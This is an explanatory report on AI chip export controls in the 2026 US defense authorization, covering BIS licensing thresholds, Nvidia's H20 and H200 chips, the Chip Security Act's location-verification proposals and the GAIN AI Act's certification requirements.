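# AI chip export controls in the 2026 US defense authorization: what was proposed, removed and enacted

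## Chip export controls and the defense bill before September 2025

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of chips used to build and run artificial intelligence. The Commerce Department writes these restrictions and can tighten or loosen them without a vote in Congress. In 2025, members of Congress tried to write their own chip rules into law through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. One proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries that US law calls "countries of concern". The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in the defense bill it passed in October 2025. The final law, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, left it out but included new limits on American investment in Chinese technology.

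### Why the United States controls AI chips

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) design do this work far faster than ordinary processors, and the same chips can serve a chatbot company or a weapons laboratory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department office that writes export rules and decides on export licenses. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies the controls by arguing that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants such models in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

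According to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, the administration wanted to deny China the best chips and keep it from finding or making substitutes, but also to limit the harm to American companies by letting them keep selling weaker chips there. Allowing those sales created a legal market for chips just under the limit, and much of the trouble in 2025 came from that market.

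People disagree about whether the policy works. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long complained that the controls encourage Chinese alternatives and freeze American companies out of the market (Fortune, 2025). David Feith, a former National Security Council official who favors strict controls, responded to that argument in his Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (2026). He pointed out that China's drive for self-reliance is older than the chip controls, and that China came to dominate solar panels and batteries although the United States never restricted comparable exports. He also said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, its main Chinese rival, and cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

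That is a large gap, but we can't tell how much of it comes from banning chip sales, because the United States and its allies have also restricted the machines that make chips. Feith testified that those machines are perhaps the most important export-control issue. Lost Nvidia sales may do little to speed up Huawei's progress if it can't get the machines, but Huang's worry is more plausible if it can.

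### How BIS licensing works

BIS gets its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress passed as part of the defense bill for fiscal year 2019 (the NDAA). ECRA covers "dual-use" items, meaning goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier export control statutes, it has no expiration date.

An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, where BIS gives each kind of controlled item a code and a reason for control. The reason for control and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a license, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). An exporter who needs one applies to BIS, which chairs a review with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy.

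The outcome of the application depends largely on the review policy BIS has set for that item and destination. Under a presumption of approval, officials expect to grant the license unless they find a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they start with no presumption either way, and under a presumption of denial, they expect to refuse. Some lawyers describe a presumption of denial as an effective ban, although BIS clarified in 2023 that its officials could still consider and approve individual cases.

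American export rules also apply to some goods made in other countries. A foreign-made item falls under them if it contains more than a minimal share of American content, and BIS can claim control over some chips because their makers used American technology, software or equipment. Without these provisions, the controls would not cover much of what they target, since the Nvidia chips at issue are made in Taiwan.

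ECRA lets BIS issue a final rule without first publishing a proposal and inviting comments, and undo one the same way. The act also prohibits anyone from charging a fee "in connection with" an export license application. Both points came up in the summer of 2025.

### The performance limits, and two chips measured against them

The October 2022 export controls covered Nvidia's best data-center chips at the time, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with two versions for China, the A800 and H800. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia got these versions under the 2022 limits by slowing the link that chips use to exchange data with one another. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

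In October 2023, a year later, BIS closed that route by rewriting the limits around computing power. The new rule defines the two categories that later bills refer to. Category 3A090 covers chips, and 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain chips over the main 3A090 limit, so a company can't avoid the license requirement by shipping the chips inside a finished server.

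The central measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform. The formula doubles it because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. TPP is therefore the data-sheet speed multiplied by the bit length, the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their results are added together. If it runs at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

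The upper tier, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92, where density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimeters. The density test covers smaller chips that have a lot of computing power for their size. The lower tier, 3A090.b, covers chips with a density below 5.92 that have either a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers fall outside 3A090 unless their TPP is at least 4,800.

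The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for shipments to China and to companies headquartered there, wherever those companies operated. It set a presumption of approval for most other destinations that required a license.

Nvidia announced its next chip for China, the H20, in November 2023. The specifications in Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* give 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits. Both routes lead to the same TPP:

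148 × 16 = 2,368, and 296 × 8 = 2,368

The H20's score of 2,368 is 49% of the 4,800 threshold and 32 points below the lower tier's first test, which starts at 2,400. If the H20 has the same 814-square-millimeter die as the related H200, its density is about 2.9, below the second test's limit of 3.2. When the chips appeared, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis remarked that Nvidia had placed them right at the limits for both performance and density.

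The H200 is a much stronger chip, which Nvidia sells elsewhere in the world, and its data sheet needs more care. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. Those speeds assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic when many of the numbers are zero. BIS counts only "dense" operations, without the shortcut, and the dense speeds are half the advertised ones. EvoKernel's *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB* lists them as 989 and 1,979 trillion. At 8 bits:

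1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H200's TPP is therefore 3.3 times the threshold. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a later Bureau of Industry and Security rule, names the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP under 21,000. This is consistent with the dense figure but not with the advertised one, which would give a TPP of 31,664.

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
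| Dense speed at 8 bits (trillion operations per second) | 296 | 1,979 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Share of the 4,800 threshold | 49% | 330% |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 4.8 |

The last row shows memory speed, which TPP leaves out. The H20 has 15% of the H200's computing power as measured by TPP, but it moves data in and out of memory 83% as fast. Memory speed matters a great deal for inference, which means running a trained model. SemiAnalysis found that one of Nvidia's new chips for China beat the H100 by more than 20% at running large language models. A chip could therefore fall well below the legal limit and still be very good at inference, which Chinese companies badly wanted to do.

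### The AI Diffusion Rule

Despite the limits on chips for China, a Chinese company could buy them through a third country or rent computing power from a data center there. In December 2024, BIS extended its controls on China to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. On January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set out worldwide controls.

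The rule sorted countries into tiers. The top tier held the United States and 18 close partners, whose buyers would need no license. Most of the world fell into the middle tier. Data centers there could apply for advance approval, with a presumption that they would get it, and BIS would cap the total computing power each company could install in each country. China, Russia and North Korea were in the bottom tier, under a presumption of denial. The rule would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private.

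Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but on May 13 the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), said the rule would have stifled innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries that the Biden administration had put in the second tier. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement staff not to apply the rule. BIS promised to formalize the rescission by regulation and to issue a replacement later.

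In June 2026, more than a year later, Feith testified that the administration had still not formally replaced the rule. The Biden administration had folded some older restrictions into it, including those on selling to Chinese companies outside China. In Feith's reading, when enforcement stopped, subsidiaries of Chinese firms in places such as Malaysia and Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Nvidia's newest chips, although their parent companies in China could not. Feith thought the administration had some good reasons to drop the rule but objected to the gap this left.

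### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a license until April 2025, when the government told the company it would need one. The government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and the requirement would last indefinitely, according to the company's securities filing, quoted in TheFly's *Nvidia sees Q1 charges of $5.5B due to H20 products* (2025). The worry was about the chip's fast connections to other chips, according to Nellis and Freifeld's Reuters report, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. AMD's MI308 needed a license too.

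Officials did all this without changing the 4,800 threshold. They restricted the H20, a chip well below that threshold, by notifying Nvidia directly, so a company that designed chips to the published limits could still face controls. Nvidia had expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and orders, but Fortune (2025) reported in June that the write-down was $4.5 billion.

In July the administration let the sales resume. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to object. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* noted that Moolenaar called for a new set of rules rather than a renewed ban on the two chips. Ten days after his letter, five Democratic senators, including minority leader Chuck Schumer, also wrote to Lutnick.

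In August, BIS approved sales of the H20 and the MI308 to China on the condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed to two legal problems. First, the Constitution's Export Clause forbids Congress to tax exports, and the Supreme Court has used it to strike down even taxes on export shipping documents and insurance. Second, ECRA bans license fees. The Congressional Research Service later noted that no court appears to have interpreted that ban, so it is hard to predict how a challenge would go.

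Another objection, from some former officials, was that the United States had long refused to bargain with China over export controls and now seemed to be trading them for revenue and concessions. The H20 was one example. In July BIS had also dropped license requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies.

US permission to sell the H20 did not guarantee that Chinese companies would buy it. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over supposed security problems in the chip, and Bloomberg reported in August that the Chinese government was urging companies to avoid it. The Congressional Research Service suggested that China might be using the complaint to press for technical disclosures and better chips. Its options for Congress included writing existing BIS rules into law and barring the US government from taking a share of profits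 in return for licenses.

### How Congress makes a defense bill

Members of Congress with chip proposals in 2025 had good reason to try to add them to the NDAA. Congress had enacted an NDAA for 64 consecutive fiscal years through 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Proposals that would struggle to get a vote alone can be enacted as part of it, as ECRA was in 2018.

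The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each draft and amend a defense bill. In the House, the Rules Committee then chooses which amendments members may offer on the floor. It has sometimes allowed hundreds, but an amendment it leaves out normally gets no vote. The Senate schedules amendments by unanimous consent, so a single objection can delay them. Much of the amending therefore happens through a manager's amendment, a package that the senators in charge of the bill assemble and the Senate adopts as a whole. The one in October 2025 contained 48 amendments and passed by voice vote, according to Roll Call's *Senate passes NDAA after securing amendments deal* (2025).

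Both chambers must pass identical text. Traditionally, a conference committee with members from each chamber works out the differences. For fiscal 2026 and three of the four years before it, the leaders of the Armed Services Committees negotiated the text instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). Each chamber then votes on the whole package.

The Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee oversee export controls, which are outside the Armed Services Committees' jurisdiction. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) had argued that no administration could make full use of export controls without action by Congress. The House Armed Services Committee typically requires a letter from the other committee's chair before a member can offer an amendment in that committee's area. By custom, the negotiators of the final text also seek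 the consent of the other committees' leaders. A chip provision could therefore pass the Senate in the manager's amendment and still be dropped from the final text because a few leaders withheld their consent, without either chamber voting on it separately.

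## The Chip Security Act and the House bill, May to September 2025

A company applying for an export license tells BIS who will receive its chips and where, but BIS has few ways of checking months later that the chips are still there. By 2025 there was plenty of evidence that smugglers had bought Nvidia servers through companies in Southeast Asia and sent them on to China. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers would end up.

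Nobody knows how many chips were smuggled into China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the think tank CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Grunewald and Fist had no direct count, so they inferred the total from partial evidence such as press reports of individual deals. The range is wide enough that smuggling could be a minor problem or could undo much of the policy's effect.

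The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after the government restricted the H20 in April. It based this on sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, that is 20,000 chips in a quarter, or a rate of 80,000 a year. This estimate is within the CNAS range but doesn't narrow it much, and it counts only the trade the reporters could see. Huang had said in May that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, which was hard to believe after this reporting.

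### What the May 2025 bill would have required

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 8. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 15, joined by three other Republicans and four Democrats. In his office's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (2025), Cotton presented the bill as a way to sell more American technology abroad safely, since the government could approve more sales if it could see where chips were.

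The bill covered chips that BIS classifies under 3A090, computers under 4A090, and products listed under other headings that meet the same performance limits. It also covered any later category that replaced or closely resembled these. These categories include at least one gaming card, Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090. Its TPP is about 5,285, and 3A090 covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more even if they aren't marketed for data centers. The H20 falls just under the 3A090 limits, so the bill probably didn't cover it, even though it was the chip the US and China were arguing about that summer.

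**Location verification.** Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have had to require every covered product to have a security mechanism that could verify its location. The text Huizenga's office published, *Chip Security Act* (2025), had the same deadline. The requirement applied before a company exported a chip, re-exported it from one foreign country to another, or transferred it within a foreign country. It covered shipments to allies as well as to riskier destinations. It did not cover chips already in a foreign data center unless someone moved them again, so it would have done little about chips smugglers had already delivered.

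The mechanism could be software, firmware (the low-level code that runs a device), hardware or a physical measure. It had to use techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law. Designing a new chip takes years, so with 180 days to comply, Nvidia would have had to use features its chips already had or add software.

**Reporting diversion.** Anyone with a license or other authorization to export covered chips would have had to report promptly to the head of BIS on getting credible information of any of these:

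- the chip was somewhere other than the location in the application
- someone had diverted it to a different user
- someone had tampered with it or tried to, for example by disabling or fooling the location check.

The Secretary could also verify the location and ownership of exported chips and keep a register of where each one was and who was using it. The bill specified no consequences for a failed check, such as a new penalty or an automatic shutdown, so the practical result would have been an investigation and perhaps trouble getting the next license.

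Within a year, the Secretary and the Department of Defense would have had to study whether chips needed additional protections. The study would have had to cover ways to prevent tampering, "workload verification" (checking what kind of computation a chip is running), and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. For each method, officials would have had to estimate the cost, the effect on performance, the risk of new security holes, and how much an adversary would have to spend to defeat it at scale. If the Secretary found any of these mechanisms appropriate, exporters would have had to build them into chips within two years of the study's completion.

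From the second year, the Secretary would also have reported annually on new mechanisms and recommended where export controls could be relaxed for chips that had them. These recommendations were the part of the bill that matched Cotton's argument about selling more chips, but they would not have required any relaxation, while the location duty was mandatory.

### How signal delay reveals location

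The most discussed method of locating a chip was to measure how long it takes to answer a message. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends back the result. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

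Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the message has to go out and back:

maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a license places a chip in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a landmark server in Singapore gets the chip's reply in 10 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometers from the server. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, because a signal would need at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back. Light in optical fiber moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which lowers the maximum distance to about 1,000 kilometers. The time the chip spends computing its signature lowers it further.

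The check has ruled out mainland China but has not shown that the chip is in Johor, because the same circle includes parts of Indonesia and southern Vietnam. Replies to several servers would narrow the area to where their circles overlap.

Delay only sets a maximum distance, so a slow reply proves very little. If the same chip replied in 30 milliseconds, it could be anywhere within 4,500 kilometers, including Shenzhen, or it could be in Johor behind a congested network. A smuggler can add delay but can't remove it, so the check is good at confirming that an honest user's chip is where it should be, but much weaker at proving that a chip was smuggled. It also needs landmark servers near the places where chips are supposed to be. It is of limited use close to a border because each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometers to the radius.

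To make a smuggled chip look closer than it is, someone would have to extract its secret key and put a device holding that key near the landmark server. How hard that is depends on the chip's defenses against tampering, which is why the bill emphasized them so heavily. A chip with no internet connection won't reply. If the license required regular replies, a missing reply would be suspicious, but some legitimate customers keep their most sensitive systems offline.

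A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. If a Chinese company rented computing power in Malaysia, the chips would pass every location check because they are in Malaysia. The Chip Security Act targeted physical smuggling and would not have affected the rental market.

### Nvidia's objection, China's complaint and the redraft

Some of the alarm about the bill came from how its supporters first described it. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, told Reuters in early May that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products. According to the same report, a second aim was to stop chips from starting up if they weren't properly licensed. That is close to a "kill switch", a function that lets someone disable a device remotely. The bill that Huizenga and Foster introduced ten days later did not require a kill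 switch, but its study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips left open the possibility of one.

On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged risk of "backdoors", or hidden ways into a system, in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It did not publish evidence of a backdoor.

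David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, replied on August 5 in a company post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He denied that Nvidia's chips had any of these and argued that they never should. He said that hackers and hostile governments could find and use any control built in for the US government, and that foreign customers would stop trusting American hardware. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device designed to give the government access, and the flaws researchers found in it. He rejected the comparison to tracking and remote-wipe features on phones because those are optional software under the owner's control.

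Reber's security argument is strong against kill switches but weaker against a delay check. A secret command that can shut down thousands of chips is an obvious target, and its misuse could do serious harm if those chips ran a hospital network or a bank. A delay check has a chip sign a number and gives nobody the power to command it. Any code that answers outside messages can still have bugs, and a register of every advanced chip's location and user would interest foreign spies, but these risks are much smaller than those of a kill switch, Reber's main subject. Nvidia itself had built optional tracking software by December.

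The argument about trust doesn't depend on the engineering. The Chinese regulator based its complaint on a bill that Congress hadn't passed and that probably didn't cover the chip in question. Whatever China's motives, the episode gave Nvidia an example of a proposal in Congress causing trouble with a foreign government.

The bill's supporters had changed its text two weeks before the Chinese summons, in a redraft dated July 15 and also titled *Chip Security Act* (2025). Huizenga included the redraft's main changes in the amendment he prepared for the House defense bill at the end of August, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025).

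| | May 2025 bill | Huizenga's August amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for location checks | 180 days | One year |
| Methods named | None | On-site audits, certifications by US-headquartered companies, signal-delay checks |
| Chips covered | All in the listed categories | Only those marketed for AI data centers |
| Study of workload checks and of modifying illegally acquired chips | Required | Dropped |
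| Kill switches, geofencing and hardware-based location checks | Not mentioned | Not required |

Geofencing here means making a chip stop working outside an approved area. The sponsors in effect replied to Nvidia that Commerce could verify a chip's location without such measures. Under the amendment, an exporter might not have needed to change the chip. A company could send inspectors to count the servers, or an American cloud provider could certify that it still controlled its machines.

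The amendment did not forbid a kill switch, however. It said only that nothing in it should be read as requiring the Secretary to demand one, so a chipmaker worried about a future administration would have wanted a flat prohibition. The study also still covered any other method the Secretary thought appropriate for preventing unauthorized use, and exporters would have had to adopt any resulting improvements.

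The redraft also addressed the complaint that controls help foreign competitors. The Secretary would compare foreign chips with American ones each year, and could extend American export rules to competing foreign-made chips. If foreign chips still undermined the policy after that, the Secretary could waive the act's requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice and a quantitative justification.

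### The House decides which amendments get a vote

House members had proposed more than 460 amendments to the defense bill by midday on August 28, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Proposed NDAA Amendment Would Scrutinize Dual-Use Exports to China*, and many more followed. The proposals included Huizenga's chip amendment and Moolenaar's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a House version of the GAIN AI Act dated September 2.

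Neither Huizenga's chip amendment nor Moolenaar's GAIN AI amendment got a vote, because the House Rules Committee left both off its list of permitted amendments. The committee approved the terms of debate by 9 to 4 on September 9 (House Rules Committee, *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R. 3838) to Authorize Appropriations*, 2025). The list has 298 entries, with reference numbers as high as 1,153, so roughly one proposal in four was allowed (House Rules Committee, 2025).

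The committee did allow other amendments from both men, some of them about China. Among them were Huizenga's amendments on NATO spending and on Chinese purchases of foreign ports, and several from Moolenaar, including one directing the Defense Department to prepare for advanced AI and study China's pursuit of it.

The list gives no reasons for leaving anything out. Jurisdiction seems a more likely explanation than sloppy drafting, since Huizenga's and Moolenaar's amendments would both have written major new export rules into a bill from the Armed Services Committee. Huizenga's text was unfinished. It was marked as a discussion draft, one due date read "??", and a drafter had left a question in brackets about what record the government was supposed to keep. It also required the Secretary to report to Congress on the study's results after one year, although the study wasn't due for two. But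 Moolenaar's text had no such gaps and was also left out, so drafting can't be the whole explanation.

The House passed its defense bill on September 10 (Office of Speaker Johnson, *Speaker Johnson Statement on House Passage of the FY26 NDAA*, 2025). The bill did not include the GAIN AI Act (Nextgov, *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*, 2025). Huizenga's bill remained in the Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved a revised version by 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to the tracking page *Chip Security Act* on wtfvote.us.

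By early September, the GAIN AI Act, introduced by Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, had the support of Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. On September 4, Wicker proposed an amendment that would add several export control and sanctions provisions to the Senate's defense bill. The chip language that Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025) described in the amendment came from the GAIN AI Act, not from Cotton's bill, though this doesn't rule out location checks elsewhere in the Senate text.

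## What the GAIN AI Act would have required

The GAIN AI Act dealt with who could buy chips first, while the Chip Security Act dealt with where they went after a sale. Senator Banks filed the GAIN AI Act with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, as an amendment to the Senate defense bill on September 2, 2025. The text, printed in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), would have added a section to ECRA, the 2018 export control law, so BIS could not have undone the change by issuing a new rule.

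The amendment opens with a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force. According to this statement, demand for advanced AI chips far exceeds supply, Americans wait "many months, if not longer" for the latest ones, and chips made for arms-embargoed countries and their close partners use up production capacity that could serve Americans. It recommends that the Commerce Department deny licenses for the most powerful chips, including those with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also recommends restricting sales of weaker chips to countries of concern for as long as Americans are waiting for the same chips. The binding part of the amendment requires a license and a set of promises from the exporter, rather than a flat ban at 4,800.

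### What the Senate passed on October 9

The Senate passed its defense bill by 77 to 20. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US SB2296* (2025), includes the GAIN AI Act among the short titles in the bill that passed. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) does not list the Act among the amendments the Senate adopted separately the day it passed the bill, so the Act evidently came in with the substitute, a full replacement text from Wicker and Jack Reed, the Armed Services Committee's senior Democrat.

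The wording appears to have changed little, if at all, since September. Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues (2025) summarized the passed provision for the law firm Akin in *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process*. Their summary matches Banks's amendment on the exempt countries, the certifications, the deadlines and an unusual definition of "country of concern". The provision was section 6083 of the bill and had the same heading as the third section of Banks's amendment, so the amendment's first two sections, the short title and the sense of Congress, probably passed as sections 6081 and 6082.

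### Which chips and destinations needed a license

The GAIN AI Act would have made BIS require a license to export an "advanced integrated circuit", or any product containing one, to most of the world. The requirement would also have covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It would have exempted countries in BIS's existing groups A:4, A:5 and A:6. These groups include most NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Israel, Taiwan and Singapore. They leave out the Gulf states and most of Southeast Asia, including two US treaty allies, Thailand and the Philippines.

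BIS's 2023 rule already required licenses for exports to the Gulf states, but not to Malaysia, Thailand or the Philippines. The Senate text would therefore have restored some of the reach of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing in May.

A chip counted as advanced if it met any one of these tests:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2
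- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, a connection to other chips of at least 1,100, or a combined total of at least 1,700

The bandwidth test was the important addition because BIS's limits did not cover memory bandwidth. The H20 falls just below both TPP thresholds, but its memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second, nearly three times the limit.

It is unclear whether the Senate text would have covered the H20, because its definition begins with an integrated circuit "as defined" in category 3A090. If this meant only chips that BIS already controlled under 3A090, the H20 would have been excluded. The phrase more likely referred to the kinds of processor that 3A090 describes, since the separate bandwidth test would otherwise have added almost nothing.

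The definition had no exception for gaming hardware, so it would have covered the RTX 4090. The text also gave BIS no way to raise the thresholds as chips improved, so the definition would have covered a growing number of ordinary products.

### Which countries triggered the certification

An exporter would have needed the extra certification only for destinations under a "comprehensive United States arms embargo" and for countries of concern. The amendment defined a country of concern as one that the Director of National Intelligence assesses is hosting, or intends to host, a military or intelligence facility associated with an embargoed country. China has been under a US arms embargo since 1989, so it would have been covered as an embargoed country rather than as a country of concern.

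Djibouti, where China has a naval base, is the clearest example. The United Arab Emirates might have been another, because American officials suspected in 2021 that China was building a military facility at a port near Abu Dhabi. The Emirates are a major buyer of AI chips, so this definition could have mattered a great deal. The amendment did not require the Director to publish the assessments, so an exporter might not have known which countries counted.

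### What the exporter had to certify

Under the right of first refusal, a chipmaker that decided to sell to a buyer in one of these countries would have had to give Americans notice of the planned sale and its terms, including the price and quantity, and then allow at least 15 business days for requests. Americans could have asked for some or all of the chips on the same terms, and the chipmaker would have had to give them priority over the foreign buyer. BIS would have run a portal for the notices and requests, with procedures for combining small requests until they matched the full quantity on offer.

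The right belonged to "United States persons", a term that under ECRA includes any company organized under American law. The amendment did not require these buyers to use the chips in the United States, so an American cloud company could have claimed chips meant for China and installed them in Europe.

The chipmaker would also have had to certify that it had no current backlog of American requests for the same chip "or a comparable circuit or product". The amendment defined neither "backlog" nor "comparable". It referred to requests rather than firm orders, set no minimum size for them, and did not distinguish late deliveries from the normal wait for a manufactured product. BIS would have had to settle these points in its regulations.

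To protect future supply, the chipmaker would have had to certify that it could not foresee the export causing such a backlog or reducing production capacity for American buyers. This forecast had no time limit, and a cautious company would have hesitated to sign it because demand two years later might be higher than expected.

The remaining certification was that the chipmaker was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms for the chip than it gave Americans. This covered all foreign buyers, so a discount for a French company could have held up a sale to China.

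BIS would have had to deny any application that lacked the certification, and the amendment contained no waiver, even for national security. BIS could still have refused a license to an exporter who provided the certification, under its usual policy. False statements would have brought penalties, which BIS would have had to set out in its regulations within 90 days of enactment. The certification requirement had no delayed start date, so exporters might have had to certify for up to three months before BIS explained how.

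### How the later bills changed the text

After the Senate vote, the sponsors introduced two revised versions as separate bills, both titled the *GAIN AI Act of 2025*. Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, introduced H.R. 5885 in the House on October 31, 2025. Banks introduced S. 3150 in the Senate on November 6, with Warren, Cotton, Schumer and two other senators.

| | Senate-passed text | H.R. 5885 | S. 3150 |
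|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | At least 15 business days | At least 15 days | At least 15 business days |
| Chip thresholds | Two tests combining TPP and density, plus bandwidth | The same, plus any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more and anything in 3A090 or 4A090 | Same as H.R. 5885 |
| Data center test | None | Excludes products not designed or marketed for data centers | Same as H.R. 5885 |
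| Exemption for trusted American companies abroad | None | Yes | Yes |

The data center test excluded gaming cards. Both bills also listed the bandwidth test as an alternative to the BIS categories, which ended the doubt about whether the H20 was covered.

The new definition of a backlog mattered more. Under S. 3150, a request counted only if a purchase order, contract or similar document specified the quantity, price and delivery time, and the chipmaker could not fill it within "commercially standard production and delivery lead times". H.R. 5885 has nearly the same test. Orders that a chipmaker could fill within normal lead times would therefore no longer have blocked a sale. Both bills also limited the supply forecast to 12 months and to what the company could reasonably foresee from information it had, including what it had told investors, so a chipmaker that had told shareholders it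 was sold out for the year would have had trouble certifying.

Both bills would have required an American buyer to take "material steps" toward a purchase within 15 business days of asking, so that buyers would not tie up a sale with requests they never meant to complete. The bills also barred officials from choosing among competing American buyers. S. 3150 would not have made chipmakers publish customer names, prices, contract terms or delivery schedules, whereas the Senate-passed text required them to disclose the price. S. 3150 also exempted chips that a company designs and makes exclusively for its own use.

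The exemption for trusted companies would have loosened existing controls. An American company with this status could have sent chips to its own data centers abroad, for example in the Gulf, without the usual license, as long as it kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, it would have had to meet security standards, keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, and have no more than 10% ownership from countries of concern. The bills did not expressly forbid these data centers from renting computing power to Chinese customers, though BIS could perhaps have addressed that in its security standards.

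The two exemptions waive different regulations. H.R. 5885 cites section 742.6 of the export rules, which contains the license requirement for 3A090 chips. S. 3150 cites section 742.4, which covers a different set of controls. The citation in S. 3150 was probably a drafting mistake, and it could have left trusted companies still needing the license the exemption was supposed to remove.

### Whether the bill covered sales to allies

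Press reports differed on which foreign buyers American customers would have had priority over. MeriTalk reported that chipmakers would have had to sell to American companies "before selling abroad", and Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) also described a general priority for American customers. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) described priority over China, while Export Compliance Daily wrote of China and other countries of concern.

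Even the bill's supporters described it inconsistently. *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, a release by Chris MacKenzie from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, used the broad description. MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, written after the vote, used the narrow one.

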